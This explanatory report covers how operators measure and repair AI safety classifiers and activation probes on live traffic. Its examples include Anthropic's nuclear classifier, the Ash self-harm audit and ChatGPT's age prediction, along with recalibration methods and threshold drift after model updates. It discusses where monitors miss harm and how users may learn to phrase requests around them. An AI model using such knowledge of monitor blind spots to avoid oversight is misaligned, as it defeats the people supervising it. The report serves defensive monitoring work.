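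A flag rate sets an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even if every flag in the shadow deployment was wrong, the system flagged only about one harmless query in 2,000. This is a much stronger result than a low false positive rate on synthetic dialogues, because the live traffic included all the unusual queries Claude's users wrote that month.

However, operators can learn almost nothing about sensitivity from the flag rate. Suppose 10 queries in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system flags 0.05% of queries, or 500. The flag rate is the same whether those flags include all 10 attempts and 490 false alarms or are all false alarms. A monitor that no longer recognised any harmful requests could therefore still have a low flag rate.

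Both papers also test detection on attacks by hired or volunteer testers, but neither reports a check of unflagged production conversations for missed harm.

### Thresholds set on public conversations

Cunningham and colleagues also provide a rare test of whether a threshold chosen on public data works on a company's own traffic. They set the thresholds of several systems so that they would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs. They then report how much production traffic each system refused:

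| System | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's message and the reply | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

The first system refused about three quarters as much production traffic as expected from the WildChat setting, and the second, a cascade, refused less than two fifths as much. The cascade's figure is harder to interpret because its second stage can refuse only queries that pass the first, so the whole cascade may also have refused less than 0.1% of WildChat.

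The thresholds therefore transferred only roughly, but far better than the synthetic-data thresholds of CRA-Net, the network from the previous section. An operator could have relied on WildChat to learn whether a monitor would refuse one query in a thousand or one in ten, but not to plan a review team's workload, since the estimate might be more than twice the real figure.

The lower rates may have several causes. WildChat may contain more requests that resemble weapons questions, while a large share of Claude's traffic is about software. The replies in WildChat also came from ChatGPT, not Claude. The systems guarded different Claude models, so some of the gap between the first two systems may come from the traffic and not from the classifiers.

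A classifier that refuses less than expected can miss harm it could have caught. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of production queries, it could have lowered the threshold of the single classifier until refusals rose from 0.038% to 0.1%, which would have caught at least as much harm and probably more. A threshold set on the wrong population can lose sensitivity in this way without anyone complaining.

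Classifiers with the same average refusal rate can also affect groups of users differently. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other two did. A company that looked only at the overall rate could miss a problem that mainly affects chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic might yield better classifiers.

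### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

Anthropic has also described how one classifier performed on synthetic prompts and then on live traffic. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. After testing Claude for a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

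Synthetic prompts let Anthropic and the agency test the classifier without the agency sharing classified material, which it could not do, or Anthropic sharing users' conversations, which it did not want to do. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts for validation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. In a post about the project, Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

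All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the false positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If one in a thousand real conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, about 2.5% of flags would be correct at that rate, compared with 49% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The synthetic test results are consistent with either rate.

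Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and it raised some false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed this news. This is a clear example of dataset shift, because the harmless test prompts covered the topics that the developers had thought of, and users later had a new reason to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

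Anthropic writes that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data but that the classifier still performed well. It gives no error rates from live use. Its one concrete example of a correct flag comes from its own testers, who sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This is a useful check that the system works from end to end, but professional testers' prompts may resemble the synthetic ones more than a real attacker's would. Anthropic does not describe any review of unflagged conversations, and the summarising tool cannot find missed cases because it only receives conversations that another tool has already flagged.

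### The Ash audit

The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash shows how much more an operator can learn by looking beyond what its monitor flags. Slingshot AI trained Ash's safety classifier on real usage, so the audit shows how well a monitor can perform when its training data comes from the product it monitors. That gives a comparison for classifiers trained on synthetic dialogues, but it does not test whether they transfer to real traffic.

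Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot is trained to offer a crisis line when a user shows signs of suicide risk or self-injury. A separate classifier screens the user's messages. A fast first stage flags possible cases, a language model checks them, and the app then displays a banner with crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. The LLM judge read each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement.

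| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 | 3 |

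The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning a crisis line, although the user had received one a week earlier and received one again three days later.

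The January 2026 version by Stamatis and colleagues describes these three as edge cases more than true misses, but the revised version counts them all as failures.

The failure rate depends on the denominator:

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.75% |

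The first rate is very low mainly because most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. The second includes many harmless conversations, since clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 344 they reviewed. The third measures how often the chatbot failed when the classifier had also failed. Stamatis and colleagues define their main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed cases in which neither layer provided crisis resources. Taken literally, that definition gives 3 of 80, or 3.75%, but they report 0.38%.

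None of the three figures is the share of at-risk users whom the whole system failed. The total number of true cases is unknown, because clinicians in this part of the audit did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. If all 456 were true cases, the system failed in 3 of 536 cases, or 0.56%. If none were, it failed in 3 of 80, or 3.75%. Among conversations that the judge flagged, the true figure is between those two, probably nearer the lower one.

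The same uncertainty affects the classifier's sensitivity. At best, it caught 456 of 536 true cases, or 85%. If only half of the 456 were true cases, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. So even a classifier trained on real conversations from its own product missed at least 15% of the true cases that the judge found. If a monitor trained on synthetic dialogues caught 80% of cases on live traffic, that alone would not show that the synthetic data caused the misses, because the task itself may be hard.

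One user explained a private code to the chatbot Ash, in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or scars, and colours stood for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash recognised their meaning and offered help. A language model asked to write examples of suicidal users would be unlikely to produce this code, and a classifier trained on other people's conversations could not have learned it.

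### What the audit may have missed

The review rule became stricter between the two batches because the September rule produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle. Clinicians confirmed 16% of the conversations they reviewed under the September rule and 51% under the December rule.

The September and December batches are hard to compare because September's looser rule let in more doubtful conversations. The classifier's sensitivity was at most 87% in September and at most 82% in December. These upper limits assume the classifier was right every time it flagged a doubtful conversation, so the lower figure in December does not mean the classifier got worse.

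The September data are somewhat reassuring about the stricter rule. The judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of its four readings, and none was a case where both layers had failed. All three known failures had at least three flags. By the rule of three, up to about 0.94% of conversations with one or two flags could still be failures.

A bigger gap in the January version is that no clinician reviewed the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag, so Stamatis and colleagues called the 0.38% figure a lower bound. The revised version adds the blinded review, described earlier, of 600 random conversations. The judge had flagged all six true cases in that sample, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

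Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to offer resources in at most 0.50% of all conversations. Only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so Ash could fail in half of the true cases without exceeding this limit. Six successes out of six are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. To show that Ash fails in no more than 5% of true cases, clinicians would need to find about 60 such cases with no failures, which would take a random sample of about 6,000 conversations.

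The revised version also estimates the total number of failures by dividing the three known ones by the judge's sensitivity. The estimate for the 20,000 conversations ranges from three, if the judge catches every case, to about 5.5, if it catches only 54%. This assumes that Ash fails equally often in the cases the judge catches and the cases it misses. But all three systems have more trouble recognising indirect references to self-harm, so failures may be concentrated in the conversations the judge missed.

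Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund the research of a fifth. The team kept the transcripts private to protect users, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Users who agreed to share their data may also differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the chatbot.

### Self-harm classifiers on ChatGPT and Claude

Companies that run the largest chatbots publish many percentages, but few measure how well a safety classifier works. In December 2025 Anthropic described the classifier that triggers a crisis banner on Claude.ai, but did not give its error rates or say where its training data came from. The percentages in that post measure Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of synthetic messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. When continuing real conversations that older models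 had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately in 91%.

The Ash audit shows that a chatbot can respond well when the classifier misses a case, so these results do not measure how often the banner appears when it should. Anthropic's protocol for conversations about self-harm adds only that the company regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company was adjusting the thresholds in response. The post is direct evidence of missed harm on a live product, but OpenAI does not give a rate or say whether the classifier was trained on synthetic data. It also does not say whether it found the failures by sampling unflagged conversations or in some other way, such as through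 complaints.

Two other sets of figures from OpenAI are easy to mistake for live error rates. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI also reports reducing unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, but this again measures the model's replies rather than a classifier's errors. OpenAI also publishes results on "Production Benchmarks", whose conversations resemble real traffic more closely than those in its older tests. But it chose many of the mental-health cases because its existing models handled them badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

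*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally, with two similar open models that label content according to a written policy. On an internal moderation test, Safety Reasoner was right 52.2% of the time and the open models 46.3% and 43.6%.

These figures understate how often the models applied a single policy correctly, because a model got credit for a text only if it applied every policy correctly. A model that got each of ten policies right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not describe how it chose the texts, so the results cannot be converted into error rates on live traffic. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than the open models, but does not specify whether such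 examples are real or synthetic.

Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini probes, described earlier, included real product traffic among the harmless prompts, but the tests don't show what share of real users' attacks the probes miss.

Human review of live flags could provide better figures. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative if a user seems to be in serious danger. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small team of trained reviewers examines it before anyone is alerted. OpenAI could use the reviewers' decisions to calculate the share of flags that are correct, but those decisions alone would not be enough to calculate sensitivity, because reviewers see only flagged conversations (the verification bias described earlier).

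### Age prediction on ChatGPT

News reports give a missed-case rate for ChatGPT's age-prediction model, which doesn't detect harm but triggers extra protections when it predicts that a user is under 18. The model at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would not get the extra protections.

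OpenAI replied that its model performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. To calculate the 12%, OpenAI must have known the real age of some users the model had classified as adults. The reports do not explain how it knew, how many users it checked or whether the training data included synthetic examples. The figure also applies to only one point in the model's development.

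The model also misclassifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the version for teenagers after the worldwide launch, but it gives no error rate. Without that rate, the 12% figure is hard to interpret, because OpenAI could catch more minors by lowering the threshold, which would also restrict more adults.

OpenAI is more likely to find out when its model mistakes an adult for a minor than when it mistakes a minor for an adult. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, an adult classified as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-verification service. Each such correction gives the company a labelled false alarm. A 15-year-old classified as an adult has little reason to report the mistake. OpenAI also writes that it uses what it learns from deployment to refine the model.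 If it learned mainly from corrections, the model would restrict fewer adults over time but might miss more minors, and complaints would fall whether or not it did.

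## Recalibrating and updating a monitor

An operator whose monitor does badly on real traffic can often repair it without retraining it. When a prediction model is moved to a new hospital, medical statisticians use repairs that range from changing one number to rebuilding the model with new inputs. More extensive repairs generally need more labelled cases.

### From a new threshold to a new model

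| Update | What changes | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Which scores trigger a flag | Harmless live conversations, to reach a chosen false positive rate |
| New intercept | The log odds of every score, by the same amount | The new prevalence or a small labelled sample |
| New intercept and slope | Also how far apart the log odds are | A larger labelled sample |
| Re-estimate some weights | How much certain inputs count | Enough harmful cases for each weight |
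| Refit | All the weights | Many labelled cases |
| Add new inputs | What information the model can use | The same, plus data on the new inputs |

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for changing the intercept, changing both the intercept and slope, and refitting. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, also lists adding inputs, such as a newly discovered medical marker. For a harm monitor, an added input might be the conversation's length or language.

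An operator may be able to move the threshold without any harmful examples. To get a false positive rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 harmless live conversations and set the threshold near the tenth-highest score. But this doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the monitor misses.

To change the intercept and slope, the operator fits a logistic regression to labelled conversations, as in a calibration test, and then uses the result to correct new scores:

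logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(score)

Suppose the intercept a is −5.5 and the slope b is 0.6. A score of 0.99 has log odds of ln(99), or 4.60. The corrected log odds are 0.6 × 4.60 − 5.5 = −2.74, which correspond to a probability of about 0.06. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.015, and a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.51. The prior-odds correction described earlier is the same formula with a slope of 1.

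The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so a corrected probability threshold of 5% flags the same conversations as an original score threshold of 0.986. An operator who only needs flags can skip the formula and move the threshold. Corrected probabilities are more useful when different levels of risk trigger different actions, or when the operator wants to weigh false alarms against missed harm.

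### Choosing how much to change

With a small sample, a simpler update is usually safer, because every extra number that the operator estimates can pick up chance patterns. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure to decide how much to change. The operator refits the whole model to the new sample, then compares it with simpler versions:

1. If the refitted model is not significantly better than the original, keep the original.
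2. Otherwise, compare it with the original model with a new intercept. If the refitted model is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original model with a new intercept and slope. If the refitted model is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and slope. If it is, adopt the refitted model.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the refitted model improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. Testing every possible update separately would increase the risk of changing a model that needed no change. The fixed order keeps that risk close to the chosen level, usually 5%, although the risk was 7–8% in simulations with small samples.

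One example is a model that predicts which prostate cancers are indolent, meaning unlikely to cause serious illness. Among the patients used to develop it, 20% had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men from a screening programme. The model's predictions for these men were far too low, with a calibration intercept of 2.58, meaning the actual odds were about 13 times the predicted odds. The slope was almost perfect at 1.01. The refitted model was much better than the original but not significantly better than the original with a new intercept (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that the refitted model would have a calibration slope of only 0.86 in further patients, or 0.76 if they had refitted it to just the first 100 men.

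The procedure can also select a full refit. For a model that predicts death after a brain injury, it selected one when given a sample of 822 patients, although the AUROC rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. With smaller samples drawn from the same patients, it mostly selected the original model or a new intercept and slope.

Fully refitting a harm monitor often involves too many weights for this test. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, so it could fit a few hundred labelled conversations perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The operator could instead apply the procedure to a small model whose inputs are the monitor's score and perhaps the conversation's length and language. To decide whether to retrain the monitor itself, the operator can compare the old and new versions on held-out conversations.

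Monitors with several labels need even more data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to such models. Refitting a model with eight inputs means estimating nine numbers if it has two possible labels and 27 if it has four.

Vergouwe and colleagues assume that the new sample is random and representative. If an operator recalibrates on flagged conversations without weighting the sample, the corrected probabilities will be much too high for ordinary traffic. Even a random sample may contain too few harmful cases. With 25 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval for a new intercept is wide enough that the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5.

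### Matching the repair to the shift

Recalibration cannot improve how well a monitor ranks conversations. As long as the correction preserves the order of the scores, every harmful conversation still scores above the same harmless ones, so the AUROC stays the same.

Suppose a monitor gives two short harmful conversations scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two short harmless ones 0.6 and 0.5. It gives two long harmful conversations 0.4 and 0.3, and two long harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. If each harmful conversation is paired with each harmless one, the harmful conversation scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, and no single correction of all the scores can raise it. But if the operator adds 0.45 to the scores of long conversations, every harmful conversation scores above every harmless one. A separate threshold for long conversations would work equally well.

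This works only because the monitor already scores harmful long conversations above harmless long ones. If both had the same range of scores, a lower threshold would catch more harm only by flagging more harmless users. The monitor would then need different training data or a different design, such as the rolling-attention probe that Kramár and colleagues built for long prompts.

| What changed | Repairs that can work | Repairs that cannot |
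|---|---|---|
| Harm became rarer or more common, and nothing else changed | New intercept or threshold | Retraining on another balanced set without correcting the scores |
| Scores are too extreme | New intercept and slope | New intercept alone |
| One language or length gets low scores, but in the right order | Separate thresholds, or language or length as an input | One new threshold for everyone |
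| Users bring new kinds of conversation that the monitor ranks wrongly | Retraining on those kinds, or a new design | Any change of threshold, intercept or slope |
| The operator changed the definition of harm | New labels and retraining, or a new prompt for a prompted monitor | Recalibration on the old labels |
| Users found a way around the monitor | Training on the new attacks, or adding a different monitor | Recalibration on ordinary traffic |

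A change in prevalence does not always require a new intercept. In the brain injury example, 34% of the new patients died, compared with 24% of the original ones, yet the calibration intercept was almost zero. The model's inputs, such as age and pupil reaction, already accounted for the difference. Similarly, if harm becomes more common because more users make blatant requests, a well-calibrated monitor will give more conversations high scores and may need no correction.

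Developers can also reweight synthetic dialogues so that their mix resembles live traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating LLM judges, gives two conditions for this kind of correction. The same text must have the same correct label in the original and new data, and the original data must include every kind of text found in the new data. Reweighting therefore can't compensate for kinds of conversation that are missing from the synthetic dialogues.

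*dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying dataset shift in medicine, recommends restricting a model's deployment when it transfers too poorly to a new source. An operator could similarly stop a safety monitor from blocking replies in a language where it does badly, and send its flags to human reviewers instead.

### How well calibrated are existing classifiers?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Across the public test sets, each model's average calibration error was 14–29% on prompts and 11–28% on replies. The models were often overconfident. On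 a set of jailbreak prompts, one model, WildGuard, had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that do not require retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, so it changes the slope but not the intercept. They fitted the constant on one small dataset and used it on all the others. Most models improved slightly, but the average error of the best-calibrated model on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.
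- Contextual calibration gives the model a blank message and treats its answer as a built-in bias to remove. On prompts, it helped five of the six models by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but WildGuard's error rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.
- Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average answer on a batch of unlabelled texts. On prompts, it made all six models worse on average.

Temperature scaling alone cannot correct a monitor for rare harm, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Batch calibration could greatly inflate harm scores, because it divides the probability of each label by that label's average in the batch, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the average harm score on live traffic were 0.01, a conversation with a score of 0.02 would rise to 0.67.

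Some newer classifiers have lower calibration errors, though the studies use different tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. Its calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the error of a classifier for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%. A version that reasoned before answering was much harder to adjust, because 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

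Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a safety classifier's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, these models had high AUROCs, but even the best combination had a calibration error of 20.6%.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that gives every conversation a score of 0.001 has a calibration error of zero but is useless. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore relies mainly on the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and a similar measure, log loss. Both also reflect how well a model separates harmful conversations from harmless ones.

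### Adding real conversations to the training data

When recalibration is not enough, further training on a small number of real examples may work. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages about high-stakes situations, then trained them further on examples from the datasets they would be tested on. Half of these added examples were high-stakes. Adding 32 examples raised the average AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

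Probes trained on both the synthetic data and the added examples did better than probes trained on the added examples alone. This advantage shrank as the number of added examples grew, but it was still present at 256. Training on the synthetic data first and then on the added examples worked slightly better than mixing them.

These "deployment samples" came from the same filtered public datasets as the test examples, not from a live product. Collecting similar samples for a rare harm would also be much harder, because at a prevalence of 0.1% an operator would have to label about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 harmful ones. But training examples, unlike a validation sample, do not have to be random, so the operator could search flagged conversations or use an LLM judge to find candidates.

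Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to achieve half of its eventual improvement on one kind of conversation. It typically needed between 9 and 17 existing examples of the same kind, depending on what it had to detect. A dozen examples of each of several kinds of conversation that the monitor handles badly may therefore help more than a hundred of one kind, especially for tasks where training on one kind transfers poorly to others.

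### Changes in users and in the world

A repaired monitor can become inaccurate again when a company adds a product, expands to another country or changes its policy. News can also change what people ask about, as it did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, measured similar changes in medicine. They used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. All the models got worse when tested in regions left out of training. For heart failure, BEHRT, a neural network, remained the best model, but its AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.909. The AUROC of QRISK3, a simpler statistical model, fell only from 0.895 to 0.883.

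Li and colleagues also trained models on patients from before 2000 and tested them on patients from 2000 to 2010. The AUROC fell as the time gap grew. Updating the models every year kept the AUROC within about 2% but hardly improved their calibration. For heart failure, this was probably because the disease's incidence had changed considerably.

A five-year prediction takes five years to check, so even the updated models had to learn from patients seen years earlier. Li and colleagues did not test whether a new intercept based on recent incidence would have helped, so their results do not show that calibration could not be fixed. Reviewers can label a chatbot conversation within days, so a monitor's operator can correct for a change in prevalence much sooner if the labeled sample contains enough harmful cases.

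### When a new model replaces the old one

An activation probe faces a further problem, because the same conversation produces different activations after the company updates the chatbot.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the most stable.

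Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels, by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and learning a mapping that converts the new activations into approximately the old ones. The repair met the study's criterion for success in all 111 cases that needed it, but that criterion was based on AUROC, not the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while sensitivity rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, these changes would reduce the share of correct flags from about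 3.8% to 0.5%.

The opposite also happened after one update, when sensitivity fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while the AUROC changed only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed both problems. However, eight of the 11 failures came from a group of tests, most of which replaced an untuned base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most product updates.

Choosing a new threshold fixed the false positive rate. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and again set the threshold at the top 1%. Across the nine tests of this method, the average rate was within 2% of its target. Retraining would have added little, because refitting the probes on the updated models changed their AUROC by a median of 0.002. They also tried mapping the new activations back to the old ones. With one type of mapping, the false positive rate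 was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so an operator who uses this repair should also check the threshold.

The stored prompts have to resemble current harmless traffic and be harmless themselves. In the same experiments, replacing 10 of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores raised the threshold so much that the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

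Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier basis for a new threshold. When Shire and Kim increased the share of harmful prompts in it from 1% to 5%, the threshold rose and sensitivity fell to 21–32%. *CyberCane* (2026) reports mixed results for a related method in phishing detection, which splits unlabelled emails into two groups by score and treats the lower-scoring group as legitimate. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the best conventional detector had a rate of 0.2–3.4% on some older collections of email, but rates on another collection were 5–10%. The method would probably work worse for rare harms, because there would be too few harmful conversations to form a clear second group.

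### When the monitor changes what it measures

A monitor can also change the traffic it scores. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one conversation in a thousand is harmful. About 47% of its flags will be correct. If the operator bans offenders and this halves the share of harmful conversations, only about 31% will be correct, even though the monitor's error rates haven't changed.

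A falling flag rate is equally ambiguous, because harmful users may have left or may have learned to phrase their requests in ways the monitor misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations can help the operator tell the difference.

Blocking also affects the data available for the next update. If a monitor cuts off harmful replies, the logs contain only their beginnings, and a new version trained on those logs may not learn what a complete harmful reply looks like. If the operator adds only confirmed flags to the training data, those additions will include none of the harm the old version missed.

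### A monitoring routine

An operator can detect many of these changes by drawing a random sample in the same way every week. Reviewers might label 200 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones, blinded as before. Over 13 weeks, the unflagged sample would grow to 6,500 conversations. If reviewers found no harm in any of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the harmful share of unflagged traffic, assuming the traffic had not changed during that time.

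Some checks need no new labels. The operator can track the flag rate and score distribution daily and, before each model update, run a stored set of harmless and harmful conversations through the old and new versions. The stored set needs to be replaced periodically and relabeled whenever the policy changes.

The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a closer look. On a busy service, a statistically significant change in the flag rate is a poor trigger. If a monitor normally flags 1,000 of a million conversations a week, chance alone will usually change the count by no more than about 60, so even a trivial shift can be significant. A better trigger might be a doubling or halving of the flag rate, or a fall in sensitivity on the stored harmful examples. With small samples, repeated testing produces too many false alarms. An operator who runs one independent test a week at the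 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A trigger should start an investigation, which may end with no change to the monitor. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice to measure a model's performance in new data before updating it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the closed testing procedure to a medical model every quarter for six years. The procedure left the model unchanged in 12 of the 24 quarters, changed only the intercept in three, changed the intercept and slope in four, and refitted the model in five.

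After an update, the operator needs a validation set that wasn't used to choose the update. One solution is to fit the update on one period's sample and test it on the next period's. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly recalibrates loan-default models on one period's outcomes and applies them to the next period. If the operator compares several versions on the new sample and keeps the best, that sample has also been used for development, so the chosen version needs another test, which a shadow deployment can provide.
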